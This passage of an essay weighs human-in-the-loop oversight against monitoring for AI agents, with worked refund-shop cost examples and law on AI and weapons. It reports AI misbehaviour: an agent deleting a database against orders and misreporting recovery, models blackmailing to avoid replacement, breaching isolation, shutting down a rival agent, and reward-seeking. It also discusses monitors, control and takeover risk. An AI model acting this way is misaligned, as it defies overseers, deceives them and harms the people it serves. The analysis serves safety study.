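Here *u* is the chance per day that the agent attempts something it was not permitted to do, *v* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *K* is the average loss when it does. Requiring approval shrinks the first term by raising *c*, but affects the second only indirectly, for example by giving the agent fewer opportunities. The chance of an attempt depends mostly on the agent's goals, and the chance of success depends on how its ability compares with the barriers around it.

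In the original example, wrong refunds cost the shop's customers $1,000 a day without the clerk and $400 with her. Suppose the agent also tries once every 100 days to pay out money without the clerk seeing it, one try in ten succeeds, and each success costs $200,000. That adds $200 a day whether or not the clerk is there, so she still halves the total, from $1,200 to $600. If the shop installs a much more capable agent that makes a quarter as many errors but succeeds in nine tries out of ten, the total is $2,050 without the clerk and $1,900 with her, so she prevents only about 7% of the harm. If *u* were zero, the second term would be zero however capable the agent became. These numbers are invented, and better barriers would change them, but if capability grows faster than the barriers improve, the permission setting matters less and the system's goals matter more.

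The delegation model leaves out this second term because it assumes that the cap holds, and the off-switch game leaves it out because it assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person.

### A deleted database and a halted training run

Replit's AI agent builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, used it to build an application and posted about his progress on X. He told the agent to change nothing without his permission. More than a week into the project, he reported that it had deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be wrong.

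Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit would keep the development database separate from the live one and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything.

Wiener would have called Lemkin's freeze a preference, because the agent tended to follow instructions but the software did not stop it from deleting the data. The deletion can be explained without supposing that the agent had any goal other than finishing its task. The agent's own explanations are poor evidence of whether it had one, because a language model produces them in the same way as any other text. Masad's remedies turned the instruction into a constraint. A human in the loop would also have saved the database if the software had enforced the approval.

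On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access despite a constraint meant to prevent any. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the model reached a chatbot run by another company. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The company had announced a separate two-week pause in August, after some of its models breached Hugging Face's systems in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

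In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes what it changed. The company concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to have the goals and behaviour people want) to prevent harm during research. It therefore relies heavily on isolation, trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models continually test whether the isolation holds.

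OpenAI can also now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person has to give that order. Under the procedures that Fortune described in August, automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they must pause the run. At the slowest, the order could come an hour after detection, about a hundred times as long as the halt itself takes. Wiener's operator also had a working switch but received his information late.

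### Whether systems that only answer would be safe

People have long suggested avoiding the problem by building systems that give advice but never act. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would most increase some quantity, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports the result to a person.

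*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them, so the driver can ignore them. Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, read a draft and thought Karnofsky was mistaken about tools, but admitted that the institute had not yet written a clear explanation of why.

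Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, gave the explanation that summer. Google Maps has a simple measure of a good route, and a driver can easily picture following it. A plan to cure a disease or reform an economy would have far more consequences than anyone could read. The software would have to select which ones to show, and selecting well would require an accurate model of which ones people care about. Summarizing the plan therefore raises the same problem as giving a machine the right goals.

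Karnofsky's proposal works best where a person can judge the answer. Limiting an agent to recommending refunds gives real protection if a clerk can read the claims and check its recommendations. But if the tool proposed a new pricing system for the whole shop, the owner might have to accept or refuse it on trust. An owner who accepted would be carrying out a plan that nobody had checked, and the tool would have what Aghion and Tirole called real authority, even without the power to act.

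The difference between a tool and an agent is also small in the code. The last line of Karnofsky's sketch of a tool reports the best action, and replacing it with a line that executes the action would produce an agent. When Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, discussed the idea in 2011, Tallinn asked how easily somebody could extend a tool in this way.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn tools into agents because they would gain from it. His first reason was that people are slow and expensive, so a business that keeps them in the loop will lose to one that doesn't. The shop that needed 21 people to read 10,000 claims a day would be at a disadvantage as soon as a rival did without them. His second reason was that agents learn better because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect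 and which calculations to run, instead of taking whatever they are given. Even somebody who wanted only good answers would therefore have a reason to build an agent to find them.

Gwern has mostly turned out to be right. Developers first trained language models to predict text, a very tool-like task, and then made them into agents by giving them other software to use and letting them run step after step. Karnofsky himself co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own. But law can resist the economic pressure Gwern describes. If regulators required every shop to have a person approve large refunds, no shop could gain an advantage over its rivals by skipping the approval.

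Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, proposed a middle course in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One service might propose drugs, another predict their side effects and a third look for flaws in the first two. Together they could outperform people at nearly everything, including designing new services, without any system pursuing a goal of its own over many years.

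The main doubt about Drexler's scheme is whether separate services can handle long, connected work as well as one agent that keeps track of the whole task. If they can't, Gwern's argument applies again. The services are also less separate than Drexler imagined, since companies now run many copies of one general model for very different tasks. A service that looks for flaws may therefore share the errors it is meant to catch. Still, a company can give each copy its own permissions and have it start every task with no memory of earlier ones, which preserves much of what Drexler wanted.

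### A system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern machine learning, and 12 colleagues attribute the danger to agency itself in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In their account, agency combines intelligence, goals and the means to act, and a system with a lot of all three could escape human control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has intelligence without goals. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability that reflects its uncertainty. The system would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than learn to imitate the writer.

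Such a system could serve as a guardrail on agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will do harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay a claim that would cost the shop $4,000 if it is fraudulent, while paying an honest claim promptly earns $40 in goodwill. If *p* is the probability of fraud, blocking is worthwhile when *p* × 4,000 > (1 − *p*) × 40, which means when *p* is above about 1%. A guardrail would not get tired or lose practice, as the clerk might, but it would still miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones.

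If it worked, the Scientist AI would reduce *u* directly, which no approval rule does. But like the clerk, the guardrail can block only the actions that reach it. Anyone with access to the Scientist AI could also ask it which action would best achieve some aim, have other software carry out the answer, and repeat. Bengio and his colleagues have a plausible way to build one safe system, but other people would still have Gwern's reasons for building agents.

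### The conditions for dangerous power-seeking

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described three properties that would make a system dangerous in this way. It must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or hacking. It must make and carry out plans towards objectives. It must also have strategic awareness, meaning that it models fairly accurately how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system might seek it without valuing it for its own sake. A system could have all three properties even if a person approved its every official act.

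Carlsmith then estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build systems with all three properties at an acceptable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
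| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first two steps look far more likely now than in 2021. If both were certain and the others stayed the same, the product would be about 10%. Human supervision might lower the fourth and fifth figures by catching trouble early, but those figures also depend on whether a system could get around the supervision. A system might also get around law and trade, which restrain it only while it would lose more than it gained by ignoring them.

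Critics object that a machine needs no agency to cause a catastrophe, because people can do the planning. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals or awareness, and people chose its target and prepared the attack. A government could likewise use a far more capable system to seize power. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics of AI doom, also argues that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage.

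This is right, and it counts against treating tools as safe and against relying on a human in the loop, who offers no protection if they are planning the harm. But this danger is in addition to the one Carlsmith described. Someone directing a capable tool has limited attention and usually needs helpers, who might refuse or tell others, while a system that planned for itself would have neither limit.

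People interpret the breach of Hugging Face differently. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He thinks the main difference was that the models did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Breakthrough Journal agrees that the models broke instructions, got into outside databases and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

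Volition matters less for judging the risk than this dispute suggests. The *u* in the formula is the chance that a system attempts something forbidden, and either a habit picked up in training or a conscious wish can raise it. Volition, or something that works like it, would matter more for whether a system kept trying after people blocked its first attempt.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Carlsmith's table, with the first two steps treated as certain, would give 50% only if the third, fourth and fifth steps averaged about 81%. Carlsmith put them at 40%, 65% and 40%. Christiano and Carlsmith ask slightly different questions, but most of the gap between their estimates must come from how hard they think it is to give systems acceptable goals and to stop a system that lacks them.

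### What experiments show about divergence

Anthropic ran the best-known experiments on how models behave when their goals conflict with people's. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies as agents with access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model had a goal that the firm was about to abandon. The model could read in the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it used the affair to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

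Either a conflict of goals or the threat of replacement could be enough to produce such behaviour, and it almost disappeared when neither was present. Telling the models not to behave this way made it less frequent but did not end it.

We can infer little from the figures about how often this would happen in a real office. The researchers put the damaging facts in plain view and left the model few other ways to protect its goal, and they knew of no such case in real use. Some models may also have recognised the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. If that pattern is general, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it appears to be.

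A human in the loop would have easily stopped the blackmail, because anyone approving the emails would have seen the threats. The experiment is evidence that these models could make choices badly at odds with what people wanted, but much weaker evidence that they could get those choices past a competent reviewer.

Newer work looks at where divergent goals might come from. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behaviour more common. The model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing what the scores were supposed to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that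 its grader favoured one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

The result comes from one run of one model, without the safety training that might reduce the effect. But it is worrying for anyone who relies on approval, because a reviewer is also a kind of grader. If the shop trained its refund agent on the clerk's decisions, the agent might learn to write explanations that the clerk accepts, and her approval rate would rise even if the refunds got no fairer. Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

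Models have also behaved badly towards other AI agents. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes a test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Anthropic had set up extreme conditions to bring out such behaviour, so this result too shows what the model can do under pressure rather than what it usually does.

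Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers concluded that future AI systems would be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The researchers gave models the same problem many times and split their errors into a consistent lean and scatter, like the *b*² and *e*² of the delegation model. Scatter made up a larger share of the error as tasks got harder. Kinne accepts the measurements but objects that the method needs tasks with a known right answer, which much important work lacks.

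If the researchers are right, long plans to gain power are less likely, because a system that makes inconsistent errors would have trouble carrying one out. Such a system could still cause harm that takes a single step, such as deleting a database.

Longer tasks also give a system more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action is about 1% over 100 steps and about 63% over 10,000. A company that tested only short tasks could therefore easily conclude that the agent was safe.

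### How often it happens outside the laboratory

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a rare attempt to count real cases. The company found four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests that one outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released models, which is normal for such tests.

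These cases are hard to classify as permitted or unauthorised, because the tests asked for an attack, but only on a simulated target, and the target was real. Much of the blame lies with the people who set up the tests. However, a model that noticed signs that its target was real could still have stopped, and whether these models should have noticed is a question about their goals and judgement as well as the set-up.

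The apparent rate of incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but in many of those transcripts Claude may have had no opportunity to do anything similar. The first figure is probably the better guide to how often incidents occur when a model working on an attack can reach the internet, though that search missed some relevant transcripts.

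A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. A Claude model that checks other Claude models may share their errors. The search found the four known cases again, which is a useful but small test of the method. The count also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

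### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with claims about the models' abilities, their goals and the barriers around them. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards will probably limit the damage if some narrower misalignment exists. The report considers catastrophe more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of the models, where they work inside the company that builds their successors, than from customers' use.

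METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, as a best guess, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

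The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review's criticisms are more credible because a company has little reason to let through criticism it could have blocked.

If METR is right, the low rating depends mostly on a small *v*. A small *v* does offer protection, but less as models improve, and they are improving quickly. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already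 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A safety rating that depends on what a model cannot do must be re-established for each stronger model. Good evidence about a model's goals might stay valid for longer, but neither Anthropic's report nor the experiments so far provide enough of it.

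## Choosing how much autonomy to allow

A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds this year can't wait for good evidence about the agent's goals. It has to choose among four arrangements: a person decides each claim, a person approves each of the agent's decisions, a person watches the agent and can stop it, or nobody watches.

The shop should first decide what the agent can access and do, because a clerk's approval offers no protection if the agent finds a way around it. The less the shop knows about the agent's goals, the fewer permissions it should grant. How much autonomy to allow within those permissions depends mostly on whether mistakes can be undone, how fast the harm grows and how well the reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones.

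A person should make the decision when people do the task better than the system and each decision matters enough to justify paying for their time. Feng and colleagues think their lowest level of autonomy suits high-stakes work that takes expertise, and also people who are still learning a skill. A shop could easily overlook the need for practice, but if its clerks never decide claims themselves, it will eventually have nobody able to check the agent. Some people also think a human must decide whether to kill, whatever the error rates.

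Having a person approve each decision makes sense when nobody can undo a mistake, provided that the reviewer has time to read each decision and judges them well. If mistakes are easy to reverse, a shop, for example, can correct them when customers complain.

Having a person watch the system works for a stream of small decisions, where one error does little harm but thousands would do a lot. On a bad day the refund agent would lose about $21,000 an hour, which gives a supervisor time to notice. Knight Capital lost over $10 million a minute, so it needed an automatic limit. Watching does not protect against a single disastrous act, such as a missile strike on the wrong building, because the harm is done before anyone can stop it.

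Nobody needs to watch a system that can do very little harm, such as the agent that issues $5 vouchers or one that runs inside a simulation. Feng and colleagues add cases where the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. Such complexity is a reason to keep people out of individual decisions, but someone who can't follow the agent's reasoning may still notice that it is losing money.

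### The refund agent, worked through

The grown shop's agent makes about 101 errors in 10,000 claims on an ordinary day and gets every claim wrong on one day in a hundred. Each error costs $50. The careful clerk and the supervisor perform as in the earlier examples. The wage, also an invented figure, is $200 a day. Deciding every claim by hand takes 100 clerks, approving each of the agent's decisions takes 21, and watching the agent around the clock takes three supervisors in shifts.

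| Arrangement | Average errors a day | Average daily cost, with wages | Cost of errors on a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | 200 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Clerks approve every decision | 149 | $11,650 | $250,000 |
| A supervisor watches | 104 | $5,800 | $21,000 |
| Nobody watches | 200 | $10,000 | $500,000 |

When clerks do the work, a bad day comes about once in five years, because several of them happen to misread a rule at once. Leaving the agent unwatched costs less on average than approving everything it does, but its first bad day would bankrupt a shop with $300,000 in the bank. Watching the agent is the cheapest of the four options, and its bad day does the least damage.

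The shop can do better by mixing two arrangements. If, as before, the agent can pick out 500 doubtful claims that contain half of its errors, a clerk who reads only those would catch about 25 errors on an ordinary day and add about two. That brings the average daily cost down to about $4,900, including the clerk's wage. Reading the other 9,500 claims as well would make things worse, because the clerks would catch about 25 more errors but add about 47.

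So the shop should let the agent pay most claims while a supervisor monitors it, and have a clerk approve the doubtful ones. It should also keep submitting test claims in fluent and broken English, to catch faults that don't show up in the supervisor's totals.

Suppose the agent's errors are all overpayments averaging $500, and the shop loses only $50 on each because it recalls most of the money. If the shop switches to a payment method that doesn't allow recalls, an overpayment will cost it the full $500. When a clerk wrongly cuts a correct payment, the shop will still lose only $50, because it can pay the rest later.

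With a supervisor watching and a clerk reading only the 500 doubtful claims, the average daily cost rises to about $40,500. It is about $33,300 if clerks approve every payment and the supervisor stays, so full approval is now the better choice. On an ordinary day, reading the other 9,500 claims prevents about $12,600 in overpayments, but adds about $2,400 in mistakes and $4,000 in wages. The supervisor is still essential, because clerks alone would let through $2.5 million in overpayments on a bad day.

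This answer depends on having careful clerks. Hurried ones, like the clerk in the earlier example, would save about $5,000 on those 9,500 claims but add mistakes costing about $4,700, which leaves almost nothing to pay their wages. The shop might do better to hold each payment for a week. If its accountants find most overpayments within that time, the cost of an error falls back towards $50 and the shop no longer needs the extra clerks, though honest customers will have to wait for their money.

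Changing what an agent can access can matter as much as having a person review its decisions. Unauthorised payments by the more capable agent in the earlier example cost the shop $1,800 a day on average, about twice what the clerk saves by reading the doubtful claims. The shop should therefore restrict the agent's access to the bank account before it considers the clerk's duties.

### What the law requires in Europe

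Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design what the Act calls high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require them to approve each decision.

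The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate. Refund claims are not on the high-risk list, so the shop's agent probably falls outside Article 14.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

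Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and comes closer to requiring a person at each decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. In practice, this means many people can involve a human only after the decision has been made.

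In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The case was about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold the score to banks, which then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision, but the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If the score had counted only as preparation, the applicant would have had no way to learn how it was calculated, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain.

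In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority instead of formal authority. By the same reasoning, having a clerk review an agent's refund decisions probably doesn't exempt them from Article 22 if the clerk almost always follows the agent. But refusing a $50 refund may not affect anyone enough for the article to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A company that relies on the contract exception should therefore check the current text.

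### Rules for weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This policy does not require a human in the loop, though it is often described as doing so. A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to send a weapon that then picks its own targets, without anyone approving each shot. To limit the weapon's reach, the directive requires it to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input.

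The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most new systems before formal development and again before the military fields them. It waives this review for some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to approve each shot could be fatal. It doesn't cover cyber operations. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

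The policy may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hasty revision could cut testing short or weaken human judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, but on 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the policy.

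US military doctrine already points towards people monitoring AI systems instead of approving their actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military's targeting manual, revised in April 2026, describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements may be true for now, since the manual describes the future.

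A Senate committee has approved a bill that would write the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the defence bill (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

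International law has no special rule for these weapons, but the laws of war apply to them as to any others. Countries have discussed a dedicated agreement for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames the stalemate largely on the convention's need for consensus, which lets a few states block the rest.

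In November 2026, countries at UN talks agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, that the United States and Russia opposed them, and that "develop" replaced "negotiate" because some delegations objected. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the agreement a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Such a treaty would still allow a supervised system that shoots down missiles, so the Red Cross isn't asking for a human to make every decision, only those where the target is a person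 or the effects are hard to foresee.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful system, defend it by saying that an official makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

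Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the institution, in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Then the public must have a chance to review and approve that justification before the agency may use the system. The refund shop could get this evidence from a few weeks of test claims, but an army would find it much harder, because it can't easily check afterwards who was a civilian.

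Agencies often don't know basic facts about how their AI systems will be overseen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but under Green's proposal none could go into use until someone knew whether it would be continuously monitored.

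Green's test is more work than it sounds because it needs repeating. A clerk who reduces errors now may add them once the agent improves, so last year's evidence can be out of date. It would also be fair to demand similar evidence about the people who decide now. Otherwise an agency might keep a worse human process merely because nobody has had to justify it.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an independent body with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, which could be quicker for minor updates.

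A level 4 certificate for the refund agent would give the shop some assurance that the agent stops for the actions on the approval list, but it wouldn't show that anybody reads what they approve. Feng and colleagues similarly note that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a simple approval first have about the same risks. They also ask how to prevent an agent with bad aims from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The quick renewals may be another weak point, since the Waymo release that made cars pass stopped school buses was an ordinary update to software already in use.

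### Should a person approve every action?

Developers of AI agents have generally opposed rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argued in its study of agent autonomy that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. The company would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this question because it sells agents that are worth more to customers when they run with fewer interruptions.

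In a test with 1,053 paid developers, the researchers replaced one permission request partway through a Claude Code session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, would have blocked 89% of such commands. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made auto mode the default in most plans that August. If people and auto mode miss commands independently, having a person also review every request would cut the share of dangerous commands that get through from 11% to about 9.5%.

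The developers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. A full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that each check wrongly blocks. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have nearly solved attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. An outside firm that Anthropic hired made 720 such attempts and none succeeded, but real attackers will try others. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

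Supporters of mandatory approval have a reasonable worry. If the law lets each company choose its level of oversight, competition will push them all towards less of it, as Gwern argued, and a rule requiring approval is much easier to inspect than one requiring a person to be "in a position" to intervene. The evidence seems to favour a compromise that requires approval only for a short list of dangerous actions. The Pentagon already does this for software, where since September 2026 a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to code that matters for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In Anthropic's sample, fewer than one action in a hundred looked irreversible, so a person who had to approve only those might still be paying attention when one came up.

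### Signs that the level is wrong

Near-universal approval is the best-known warning sign that people have stopped reading requests, but it doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may deserve approval. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. In the refund shop, the careful clerk would approve 98.5% of the agent's decisions and the hurried clerk 98.6%, so the manager couldn't tell them apart by their approval rates. Test claims would make the difference clear, since out of 100 claims that the shop knows to be wrong, the careful clerk would catch about 50 and the hurried clerk about 20. Measuring how often they wrongly overturn the agent takes more work, because out of 5,000 correct decisions the careful clerk would overturn only about 25 and the hurried clerk about 50.

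The shop should also count the decisions it reverses after an appeal or audit, and record whether the agent or the clerk made each one. If reversals of the agent's decisions are rising, the shop should send more claims to the clerk or go back to an earlier version of the agent. If most reversals undo the clerk's changes, the clerk should step in less often. Complaints alone can mislead, because they may rise just because customers learn that complaining works, and overpaid customers rarely complain.

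The shop can test whether its supervisor would stop the system in time by staging a fault without warning and timing the response. With $300,000 in the bank, the shop could survive about 14 hours of a bad day if payments can be recalled, but less than an hour and a half if they can't. A supervisor who takes two hours to notice would be too slow in the second case, so the shop would need an automatic limit on total payments.

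A growing queue of approval requests, like Waymo's during the San Francisco power cut, suggests that the limits on autonomy are too strict, or at least that there are too few reviewers.
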